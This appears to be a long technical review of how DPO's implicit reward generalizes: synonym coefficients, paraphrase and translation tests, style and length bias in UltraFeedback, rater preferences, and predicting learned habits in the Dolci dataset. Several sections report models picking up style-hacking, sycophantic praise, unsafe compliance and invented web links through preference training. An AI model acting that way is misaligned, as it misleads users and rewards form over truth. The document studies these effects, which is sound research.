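$$\rho_{k,j}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_j] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<j}) - \pi(v_j \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}) + \big\langle \pi(\cdot \mid \bar x, \bar y_{<k}),\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, v_{<j}) \big\rangle$$

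The first term is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't. The next two subtract the probability of each token in the other's place, and the last is the overlap between the two next-token distributions. When the tokens match, ρ is positive, but it can be negative when they differ. This is most likely when each token would fit well in the other's place, such as with synonyms.

Suppose a prompt has four possible one-word answers. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.3, and "no" and "nope" 0.1 each. In the training pair, "yes" is the preferred answer and "no" is the rejected one. All four words follow the same prompt, so the similarity is the same positive number for all of them and only the coefficients matter. The overlap term is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.36.

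| Answer | ρ with the chosen "yes" | ρ with the rejected "no" | Net effect on its reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.36 | −0.24 | +0.60 |
| "certainly" | −0.44 | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| "no" | −0.24 | 1.16 | −1.40 |
| "nope" | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.40 |

"Certainly" loses reward although it means the same as the chosen answer, and it loses exactly as much as "nope".

The paper's Theorem 2 generalizes this tie. It assumes that internal states stay fixed, that every training answer is one token long, that both kinds of reward can fit the training pairs perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appeared as training answers. Under these conditions, both rewards eventually fit the training pairs, but the implicit reward's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50 per cent throughout training. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly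 at least the test pairs that the "max-margin separator" does. This separator is the direction that separates the internal states of chosen and rejected training answers by the widest margin.

The difference between two tokens' log probabilities is the inner product of the internal state and the difference between the two token vectors. Training changes only the vectors of tokens that occur in the training answers. For two unseen tokens, the difference in log probabilities therefore stays as it was in the reference model, so their log ratios are equal and the implicit reward margin is zero.

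For the explicit reward, the theorem's guarantee depends on how good the model's representations are. In the agreement experiment, they were good enough for the separator to rank all the reworded pairs correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97 per cent of them in the others.

### Why the preference reversed

Theorem 2 predicts an accuracy of 50 per cent, but the measured accuracy was 2 per cent. The reversal must come from something the theorem leaves out, either longer answers that share some tokens with the training answers, or internal states that change during training, since the researchers trained all the parameters. The paper offers the negative coefficients as an explanation, but the opening words of the answers suggest a more specific cause. Both reworded agreeing answers open with "My", as do two of the four rejected training answers. Both reworded disagreeing answers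 open with "I", which opens none of the training answers, although it occurs later in two of the rejected ones.

Training therefore lowers the probability of opening with "My". Suppose, with invented numbers, that it falls from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent while the probability of opening with "I" stays the same. The agreeing answer then starts with a log ratio of ln 0.01, or −4.6. For the two answers to end with equal log ratios, the rest of the agreeing answer would have to become 100 times more probable relative to the rest of the disagreeing answer.

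An observation by Raina and colleagues (2025) is another reason to look at the answers' openings. As Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) restate it in *MetaSteer*, the log-probability gap between two possible next tokens depends on the internal state only along the difference between the tokens' vectors. DPO pushed the state in this direction in the earlier example of "No" and "Never". Raina and colleagues therefore describe DPO as a form of steering that adds roughly the same vector to the internal state whatever the prompt. Jafari and colleagues add that for longer answers the relation is exact only where the two answers first diverge, and that it implies no common direction if the pair of tokens varies between examples.

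In the handwritten pairs, the two answers start with different words. The direction at the first word is "A" minus "My", or "In" minus "Considering", which has nothing to do with agreement. "Yes" and "no" come later, when the text before them already differs between the two answers.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a related conclusion from the training gradient. For each pair of answers, the DPO gradient is proportional to the gradient of the chosen answer's log probability minus the gradient of the rejected answer's. The contributions of shared tokens cancel, leaving those of the tokens that differ. In five models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters, 91 to 95 per cent of the entries in a representative gradient difference on UltraFeedback were close to zero, compared with 4 to 20 per cent for supervised fine-tuning, which uses only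 the chosen answer. The cancellation should be exact only in a shared opening, because after that the same word follows different text in each answer. Sasaki and Sato note that it does not occur when the answers have no tokens in common.

A model trained on a pair such as "The answer is yes" and "The answer is no" would thus have little to learn from except the last word. From the handwritten pairs, it could also learn four irrelevant openings. Using the same template for both answers would keep such irrelevant differences out of the reward, but by Theorem 2 the preference for "yes" might still not extend to "certainly".

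A minority of pairs can also have a disproportionate effect on the result. Sasaki and Sato added up the weight that DPO gave each of 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs over three passes through the data. The top tenth of pairs accounted for 52 per cent of the total in Llama 3 8B and 44 per cent in Mistral 7B. If a few hard pairs share a phrase, that phrase could influence the reward more than its frequency would suggest.

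In GPT-2 Medium, the 1 per cent of parameters most affected by Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and the 1 per cent most affected by its harmlessness pairs overlapped by 11 per cent under DPO and by 49 per cent under supervised fine-tuning. The two sets consist of different conversations, so differences in vocabulary could produce the low overlap under DPO even if the labels don't teach separate qualities.

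### Paraphrases, translations and other subjects

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* also includes a more realistic test, with six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, once as an implicit reward model and once as an explicit one, and tested it on 200 other pairs. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers with as little overlap in wording as possible, and translate them into French and Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand, and 39 preserved the meaning. They also tested the models on unfamiliar subjects, using mathematics and code from RewardBench and pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

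| Test pairs | Explicit reward, accuracy | Implicit reward, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The implicit reward's accuracy stayed above 50 per cent on every test, so there was no reversal here. The explicit reward was more accurate in all 18 comparisons (six models, three runs each) on both the original and the paraphrased answers.

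The paper concludes that implicit rewards are less robust than explicit ones to changes in wording. The table supports this less clearly than the agreement experiment does. Paraphrasing lowered both scores by nearly the same amount, 6.5 points for the explicit reward and 6.7 for the implicit reward. The implicit reward did lose a larger share of its lead over guessing (50 per cent), nearly half compared with a quarter for the explicit reward. But translation into French lowered the explicit reward's score by 10.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 3.0.

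The implicit reward was more accurate on the French and Spanish translations than on the English paraphrases, even though translation replaces nearly every word. This is hard to explain if the reward depends only on exact tokens. It must depend at least partly on something that translation preserves, which could be meaning but could also be length, layout, names or numbers.

The implicit reward was already more than 10 points behind on the original wording. The paper attributes this gap to wording too, on the grounds that ordinary test answers resemble the training answers in content but use different words. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the effect of wording hard to separate from other causes of poor generalization.

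The researchers also trained both rewards on 1,000 RewardMATH pairs, after which each ranked about 97 per cent of held-out RewardMATH pairs correctly. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, however, the explicit reward scored 98.8 per cent and the implicit one 51.5 per cent. The implicit reward had done better on those pairs, at 73.7 per cent, when trained on general chat. An ability to recognise correct solutions should have carried over from RewardMATH to RewardBench, so the implicit reward probably learned something about how RewardMATH's solutions are written instead. On code, the implicit reward again did better than the explicit one, by 74.0 to 60.4 per cent, but the reason is unclear from the paper.

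Tests on Llama 3.1 8B provided evidence against two other explanations for the gap. The gap remained when the implicit reward left out the reference model, and also when the explicit reward was based on the internal states at every token instead of the last one.

A third type of reward is the probability that a model answers "Yes" when shown a question and an answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Like DPO's reward, it comes from token probabilities, but it ranked all the reworded agreeing and disagreeing answers correctly. After training on RewardMATH, it scored 91.8 per cent on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring an answer by the probability of its own words.

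### An earlier comparison with more data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had already found a smaller gap. They trained three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on one of three preference datasets and tested them on that dataset and five others. The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52 per cent of comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in more than 90 per cent on the other datasets. Across all their tests under distribution shift, they found that the implicit reward lost 3 per cent in accuracy on average and 7 per cent at most.

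They also changed the prompts and the answers separately. In one test they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama 3 8B write new answers and GPT-4 judge them. In both tests, the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one.

On UltraFeedback itself, Lin and colleagues found a difference of less than 3 points for all three models, below the 10.6 points in the later paper. They trained on roughly 100,000 examples, compared with 2,000 in the later paper. A larger dataset contains more wordings of the same content, so it should leave fewer unseen. But the models and training settings also differed, so the amount of data may not be the whole explanation.

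Their results also cast doubt on the implicit reward's advantage in mathematics and code. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 71.7 per cent on RewardBench's reasoning pairs and the explicit reward scored 83.0. When the training data came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, the implicit reward scored higher, 73.6 to 62.0. The training data evidently affects which type does better on an unfamiliar subject.

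The gap also affects training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new answers for further rounds of DPO. The Gemma model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, started at 10.1 per cent. After two rounds, it reached 13.9 per cent with the explicit reward's labels and 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward's.

### Few answers and small models

The agreement experiment has 120 prompts and 12 trained models of each type, but only four reworded answers, with one opening for each side, so it repeats a few comparisons many times. It shows that rewording can reverse an implicit preference, but not how often this happens. Swapping the openings, to compare "I lean toward certainly" with "My response would be nope", would test whether the word "My" caused the reversal. Even if it did, the explicit rewards were learned from the same eight answers and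 did not reverse.

None of the models in the paper has more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The coefficient ρ appears in the formula for a model of any size, but the formula assumes fixed internal states. Training normally changes those states, which adds terms that could extend a preference for "yes" to "certainly". These terms did not prevent the reversal in models of about a billion parameters. Larger models may represent synonyms more similarly, so more of the preference may transfer, but neither paper tested this.

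An explicit reward can have the same problem, since it did worse after paraphrasing and translation. Such losses may be avoidable, though. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark in which the better answer depends on the user, reports that reward models' preferences persisted when its answers were paraphrased.

Developers can run this check on their own log ratio by having another model paraphrase both answers in each test pair. They should count the pairs that change order, because the change in accuracy can understate that number. A fall of 6.7 points means that at least 6.7 per cent of the pairs changed order, and more did if some wrongly ranked pairs became right.

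## Style, length and honesty in the UltraFeedback dataset

In most preference datasets, the judge picks the better answer overall rather than judging a single quality. A reward can fit those choices using any feature that better answers tend to share. UltraFeedback, which supplied the pairs for the paraphrase tests, is a widely used dataset of this kind. Its labels began as separate scores for truthfulness, honesty and two other qualities, so it is a good place to look for a reward that has learned truthfulness.

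### How UltraFeedback was made

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca 7B, and had each write an answer. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason. Truthfulness here covers agreement with both the prompt and the facts, while honesty covers only recognising and expressing uncertainty.

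A preference pair needs one winner, so the four scores have to be combined into one. Cui and colleagues averaged them to train one of their reward models. Suppose one answer scores 5 for instruction-following, 3 for truthfulness, 3 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, and another scores 4, 4, 4 and 3. The averages are 4.0 and 3.75, so the less truthful and less honest answer wins.

Cui and colleagues foresaw that style might be mistaken for quality. Models from one family tend to write alike, so if the best family always used bullet points, bullet points would predict a high score. The team therefore included strong and weak members of the same family, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so that the same style would appear in both good and bad answers. This does not help if GPT-4 itself gives higher scores to bullet points, and the team warns that AI judges can favour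 certain lengths and styles. They also made no effort to include conversations about safety, so the dataset is a poor basis for a harmlessness reward.

On 400 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback and three test sets, GPT-4 agreed with individual human judges about 60 per cent of the time, and the judges agreed with one another 55 to 58 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 33 per cent, because ties counted as a third option. GPT-4 could therefore replace a human judge about as well as another human could, but GPT-4 and the humans could share a preference for certain styles or lengths.

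### An adapter that acts only through labelled features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, devised a way to see which features preference training uses. They froze a Gemma 2 model and attached a sparse autoencoder to layer 12. At each token, a small adapter reads the model's internal state x and outputs a number for every feature. A positive number strengthens the feature, a negative one weakens it, and zero leaves it alone. With f for the features' original activity, v for the adapter's output and D for the part of the autoencoder that turns features back into an internal state, the model continues from

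$$x' = x + D\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(f+v)\big) - D(f)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Nothing else in the model can change, so whatever the adapter learns from the pairs has to pass through features that have a description in words.

The team used SimPO to train adapters for models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. The training labels came from ArmoRM, the explicit reward model in the earlier RewardBench table, and not from GPT-4. Another language model, DeepSeek V3, classified the features by their descriptions. "Alignment" features concerned topics such as honesty, ethics, flattery, harm and refusal, and "style" features concerned punctuation, lists, headings, length and tone.

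| Model | Type of feature | Share of active features without the adapter | Change with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Alignment | 22.8% | −44% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Style | 19.4% | +155% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Alignment | 19.2% | −54% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Style | 11.7% | +256% |

Much of the fall in alignment features occurs because they are measured as a share of a total, so when style takes up more, everything else takes up less. If the growth in style had displaced all other features evenly, the alignment share would still have fallen by 37 per cent in the smaller model and 34 per cent in the larger one. The fall therefore does not by itself show that training suppressed honesty.

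A feature can also be active without contributing anything. Ferrao and colleagues therefore cancelled the adapter's changes to one type of feature at a time and measured the SimPO loss, which is low when chosen answers get much higher rewards than rejected ones.

| Changes cancelled | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
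| Both types | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (the original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

In the 2B model, cancelling the style changes undid 58 per cent of the adapter's improvement, while cancelling the alignment changes undid only 1 per cent, so the reward this adapter learned can hardly be a measure of honesty. In the 9B model, the figures were closer, at 21 and 6 per cent. Cancelling both types of change left more than half of the 9B adapter's improvement, which must have come from features that DeepSeek classified as neither style nor alignment.

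Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking", and they tested this explanation by training new adapters that could not use the features labelled as style. The 2B adapter could now get its loss no lower than 3.90, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose from 56.1 to 60.1. The 9B adapter reached 2.62, almost as low as before, and its TruthfulQA score barely moved. It may still have used style features that nobody had blocked, because DeepSeek had missed 44 of the 67 style features in a sample that one of the researchers labelled by hand. Its low loss therefore doesn't prove that the larger model could fit the labels without style.

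The alignment labels are unreliable too. In the hand-labelled sample for the 2B model, 22 of the 49 features that DeepSeek had marked as alignment features were not alignment features. The category is also broad. It includes features for violence and for avoiding shutdown, which are rarely relevant in a dataset that was not collected for safety conversations, and their inactivity is not evidence about honesty. Testing honesty would require cancelling the honesty features alone.

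The adapters also damaged the models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 53 to 7 per cent for the 2B model and from 76 per cent to zero for the 9B model. The 9B model's win rate on AlpacaEval dropped from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent, and the 2B model's sample answers ran words together. Ordinary SimPO training of the whole 2B model hurt its mathematics just as badly, but the fully trained 9B model scored 78 per cent. At that size, the adapter evidently fitted the labels in a different way from full training, perhaps because it could intervene at only one layer. SimPO's reward also, unlike DPO's, uses no reference model. The study is good evidence that style alone can account for much of a general preference signal, but weaker evidence that DPO's log ratio depends on style to the same degree.

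### How a longer answer gains reward

DPO adds up its reward over all the tokens in an answer, whereas SimPO divides by the answer's length. If training makes every token 1 per cent more probable and β is 0.1, DPO gives a 100-token answer a reward of 0.10 and a 300-token answer 0.30. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's training process is itself sensitive to length. The paper's corrected version of DPO shortened answers by 10 to 40 per cent.

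Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the effect using older human labels and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76 in Anthropic's dialogues, and the averages were 38 and 35 in the Reddit summaries. Training with DPO on these slight differences produced models whose answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

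The team then computed the implicit reward on answers from the dataset and on answers the trained model had written. Length explained little or none of the variation in reward for the dataset's answers, but 30 to 46 per cent for the model's own. Someone who checked the reward for length bias only on held-out pairs from the dataset would therefore have missed it.

Park and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since the model's own answers are far longer than anything in its training data. The definition of the reward may also contribute. When the model picks the next token itself, the expected log ratio of that token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so on average each token it adds to its own answer raises the reward or leaves it unchanged. Tokens that someone else wrote can just as easily lower it. If training has slightly shifted many token probabilities, long answers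 could accumulate reward even when the judges had no preference for longer answers.

Their remedy starts from the RLHF objective and charges the policy α for every token. The derivation of DPO then runs as before, except that the reward behind the labels becomes r̂ + α|y| plus the usual offset, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

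If α = 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length term contributes 1. Before any training, the formula then gives the chosen answer a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, so the policy has little left to learn from the pair. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the chance starts at 27 per cent, and the pair strongly influences training.

With this correction, models could move further from the reference model without writing longer answers. At matched lengths, GPT-4 preferred their answers more often, by close to 20 per cent on the dialogues and 15 per cent on the summaries. Plain DPO nearly doubled the length of the answers and reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, while the corrected version improved steadily over two epochs. Park and colleagues suspect that plain DPO learns length first and then fails to learn subtler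 qualities. The training curves fit this explanation, but they come from one model size and a judge with a known bias towards long answers.

### What raters reward and what they say they value

The adapter and the length studies look at what training does with labels. Raters may also favour form to begin with. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a Gemini model read pairs of answers and mark which one showed more of a given trait, such as confidence. They then compared these marks with the raters' choices:

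$$\text{strength} = \text{relevance} \times (2a - 1)$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait, and a is the share of those pairs in which that answer won. A strength of zero means that the trait is no guide to the winner. On 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, the results included these:

| The answer … | Strength |
|---|---|
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 |
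| is more verbose | 0.16 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 |
| admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| refuses to answer | −0.05 |

Formatting has a higher strength than factual correctness, but people may still prefer an untidy truth to a tidy falsehood. If formatting differs in 85 per cent of pairs and the better-formatted answer wins 60 per cent of them, its strength is 0.17. If accuracy differs in only 15 per cent of pairs and the more accurate answer wins 87 per cent of those, its strength is 0.11. Accuracy would then matter far more than formatting in the pairs where it differed. Training a reward on such labels would still involve far more pairs that differ in formatting than in accuracy.

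The bottom of the table is more worrying for honesty. Under Askell's definition, confidence should match accuracy, yet these raters leaned towards confident answers and slightly away from those that admitted uncertainty. Some confident answers were no doubt confident because they were right, and the strengths are only correlations, so they can't separate a preference for confidence from a preference for correct answers.

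GPT-4 Turbo favoured verbosity and structured formatting more than human raters did in MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs. The strength of verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The strength of structured formatting was at most 0.23 for experts, at most 0.26 for non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4 Turbo. Findeis and colleagues did not include UltraFeedback in these comparisons, but its original labels came from a model closely related to GPT-4 Turbo.

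Asking people what they want doesn't reveal this tilt towards longer answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much various qualities mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Helpfulness and factual, informative content averaged highest among the stated priorities, at about 90 and 89 out of 100, but people weren't asked about length. Among answers to the same prompt, and allowing for which model wrote each one, length was the feature most strongly associated with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt, 1.9 for lists and headings, and −2.1 for the language of refusals and disclaimers.

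This doesn't show that people misreport their values. Those who gave a quality more importance did not put noticeably more weight on a simple text measure of it, but the measures were crude. The one for factual content counted numbers and capitalised words. They did give higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on that quality. Chen and colleagues also found that people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations put less weight on length. Stated values seem to correspond to what readers perceive, but the ratings used to fit the log ratio also vary with surface features that shape or accompany those perceptions.

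A modest bias can grow if a model labels its own answers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, trained a Mistral model on 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. They repeatedly had it write new answers, rank them by its implicit reward and train on the result. With each round, the mix of features behind its preferences drifted further from the mix the first DPO model had learned.

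### Style as a confounder

Style can enter the reward in two ways. A judge may prefer lists, or strong models may write both more accurate answers and more lists. In the second case, lists predict the winner even if the judge scores only accuracy. Model strength is then a confounder, a common cause that makes accuracy and lists occur together though neither causes the other.

Statisticians deal with a known confounder u by estimating the effect separately at each of its values and then averaging, with weights that reflect how common each value is overall. This is called backdoor adjustment. Applied to a preference label L, it reads

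$$P\big(L \mid do(x, y_1, y_2)\big) = \sum_u P(L \mid x, y_1, y_2, u)\,P(u)$$

where "do" means setting the prompt and answers by intervention instead of taking them as they happened to occur. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, build this into DPO. For Anthropic's dialogues, u is the task that people had, either seeking help or probing for harmful behaviour. It affects both the prompts they wrote and the answers they chose. The method inserts each task into the prompt in turn, computes the DPO loss every time and averages. For a dataset of Reddit answers, u is one of 18 discussion forums, of which the method samples a few.

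With a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters, the share of held-out pairs that the reward ranked correctly rose from 58.6 to 64.5 per cent on the Reddit data and from 60.2 to 62.9 per cent on the dialogues. The model's own answers to the dialogue prompts got slightly worse, winning 57.5 per cent of comparisons instead of 58.2. One step in the method seems inconsistent with the formula, because every pair keeps its original label under each inserted task even though the judge chose under only one of them. The training data therefore don't show how the choice would have differed under the other.

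The adjustment also requires every confounder to be recorded, as Le and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could record which model wrote each answer and adjust for that, which would weaken the link between lists and strong models. This would not remove the effect of a judge's liking for lists. In that case the list itself affects the label, and a method that recovers causal effects should preserve that effect. Whether the reward *should* include it depends on what helpfulness means.

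### When form is part of helpfulness

One can object that much of this "bias" is a preference for better answers. Ten steps for resetting a router are easier to follow as a numbered list than as a paragraph, and a longer answer often contains something the shorter one left out. In PRISM, readers perceived longer answers as somewhat more factual and informative, and sometimes they were presumably right. On this view, a length penalty such as Park's can remove real quality, since we can't tell from the labels how much of the preference for length to penalize.

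The objection holds for helpfulness but not for truthfulness, because putting a claim in a numbered list does not change whether it is true.

To distinguish useful form from mere polish, researchers would have to vary form and content independently, much as Chen and colleagues propose for human ratings. They could write a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, each as both a plain paragraph and a formatted list making the same claims. The difference in implicit reward between lists and paragraphs would measure the effect of form, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers would measure the effect of accuracy. Comparing the correct paragraph with the incorrect list would be most informative, because it would show whether formatting can outweigh accuracy.

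People should then use the answers as well as rate them. If readers of the list reset the router faster or with fewer mistakes, the extra reward is justified. The test should also include questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, where a list can't help. A reward that tracks helpfulness would favour the list only for the router question, while one that tracks style would favour it for both kinds of question.

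## Predicting what the Dolci dataset will reward

The UltraFeedback studies looked for style and honesty because researchers already suspected that those qualities mattered. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead searched a preference dataset for anything that separated its chosen answers from its rejected ones, and used the result to predict what a model would learn from it. They then compared their predictions with the results of an ordinary DPO run, whereas Ferrao's adapter forced training to act through labelled features. The predictions were good, which makes this the best evidence so far that people can describe in advance what preference a model will learn.

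### How Dolci's pairs were made

Dolci is the open dataset that the Allen Institute for AI used to turn its Olmo 3 language models into assistants. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the DPO portion for ordinary chat models, which has about 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote every chosen answer and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected answer, the same recipe as for SmolLM 3. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 pairs come from multi-turn conversations.

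In almost half of the dataset, then, the label records only which model wrote the answer. Such labels can still improve a model because DPO learns from the contrast between the two answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports results for a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model whose developers used the same recipe. Fine-tuning it on the large Qwen model's answers alone lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas using DPO to train it to prefer those answers to the small model's raised the score to 72.9.

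Two models so far apart in size differ in many ways. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) examined reasoning pairs of this kind and found that an important part of what the model learned through DPO was how coherently the steps followed one another, rather than whether the final answer was right. The model learned about as much from the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality as from all 16,500.

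### Writing the reward as a sum of concepts

Bhalla and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy, π_ref · exp(r/β), rescaled. They suppose that the reward combines several concepts, and that c_i(x, y) scores how clearly an answer shows concept i. Then

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i \log c_i(x,y), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \prod_i c_i(x,y)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose two answers both score 0.9 for accuracy, but one scores 0.8 for formatting and the other 0.2. The accuracy terms cancel, and the reward margin is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which gives the better-formatted answer an 80 per cent chance of being preferred. A developer who doesn't want to reward formatting can subtract its term, and the margin falls to zero. Bhalla and colleagues call this subtraction "explaining away" a concept.

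The decomposition assumes the concepts are statistically independent. If half of all answers use bold type and half use tables, independence means a quarter use both. But if the same answers always have both, the sum counts one habit twice, and no set of labels can show whether the judge liked the bold type or the tables. Subtracting one term would then affect the other. Some concepts also change sign with the prompt. Refusing is good after a dangerous request and bad after a harmless one, so a list of the reward's contents needs at least two entries for refusal.

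### Two ways to search the pairs

To find the concepts, Bhalla and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on a Llama 3.1 8B model they had fine-tuned on Dolci's supervised data. Single features are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so they grouped features that tend to be active together and had GPT-5 mini describe the groups from examples.

The global pipeline searches for parts of the dataset where answers with a given group of features tend to be chosen. It first sorts the pairs into 512 topics according to the features active in either answer. This step ignores which answer was chosen, because topics based on the labels would already reflect the preference being measured. Within a pair, a feature scores +1 if it is active on more than 1 per cent of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise.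 The pair's score is the average across the group, so if six of ten features pass the threshold only in the chosen answer and one only in the rejected answer, the pair scores (6 − 1)/10 = 0.5.

The pipeline then subtracts the average score in the rest of the dataset from the average score within the topic. If these averages are 0.1 and 0.5, the effect is 0.4. The subtraction matters because chosen answers might be longer across the whole dataset, and long answers activate more features. Finally, the pipeline keeps only effects that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data.

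The prompt-specific pipeline instead starts by finding the prompts that most strongly express a theme, such as speculative physics. It then tests whether the change from rejected to chosen answer is different for those prompts than for others. A count across the whole dataset might show that chosen answers contain more refusals, but a comparison by prompt is needed to show whether the dataset rewards refusing dangerous requests or refusing harmless requests for advice.

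### How well the predictions matched

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the Llama model on Dolci with DPO, sampled its answers to Dolci prompts before and after training, and measured how much each group of features had changed. The global predictions had an R² of 0.9, meaning they accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in these changes. The prompt-specific predictions had an R² of 0.58. The researchers had expected a lower figure for these, since many of the prompt themes cover only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

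An R² of 0.9 is very high for predictions based on the pairs alone. But the test prompts came from Dolci, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method predicts on unfamiliar prompts. The predictions and the measurements also came from the same autoencoder, so they could agree even if the verbal description of a feature were wrong.

The test measured what the model wrote, not its implicit reward, but the two are connected. Since exp(r̂/β) is simply π/π_ref, the following holds for any prompt and any feature that an answer either has or lacks:

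$$\frac{P_{\pi}(\text{feature})}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{feature})} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(\hat r/\beta) \,\big|\, \text{feature}\big]$$

If the share of answers with a table rises from 20 to 60 per cent, the probability ratio must average 3 over the reference model's answers with tables. A successful prediction of which features will spread is therefore also a prediction about the average implicit reward of answers with those features.

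### What the model learned from Dolci

The features that stood out across the whole dataset were formatting, stock refusal phrases and the typical tone of an AI assistant. The global pipeline also found many pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request. As predicted, DPO made the Llama model less safe. Its average score on safety benchmarks fell from 0.849 to 0.758, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 15.7 to 21.7 per cent. It also complied with 98.8 per cent of harmless requests, up from 88.8, so it had become more compliant in general.

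The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. For Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, Bhalla and colleagues found drops of 0.044 and 0.089. On a scale of 0 to 100, *Olmo 3* reports a drop from 92.1 to 88.9 for the larger model, but a rise from 89.5 to 89.9 for the smaller one. Bhalla and colleagues retrained the DPO models. They used the official checkpoints from before DPO, but their scores for those checkpoints differ from the ones in *Olmo 3*, so the two teams must also have tested or averaged differently.

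The prompt-specific pipeline found stranger habits. The researchers wrote 100 test prompts for each of four of them. The last column gives their best result when they tried to stop the model from learning the habit.

| Habit | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO with the best countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praising the user for nonsensical physics questions (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
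| Giving web links that don't work, on sensitive topics (total number) | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Naming a benchmark from a description without its name | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Writing a crude kind of comic fan fiction (average score for typical elements) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

The pairs behind these habits show how hard it is to name what a label rewards. In one, a user complains that nobody explains what a photon is. The chosen answer says the user is "absolutely right to be frustrated" and promises a clear physical definition. The rejected answer gives a one-sentence definition and calls itself accurate and concise. A reader could easily prefer the chosen answer for its explanation, but the label also rewards the flattery. In the fan fiction examples, the rejected answers are refusals, so the labels are equally consistent with rewarding crude comedy and rewarding compliance with harmless instructions.

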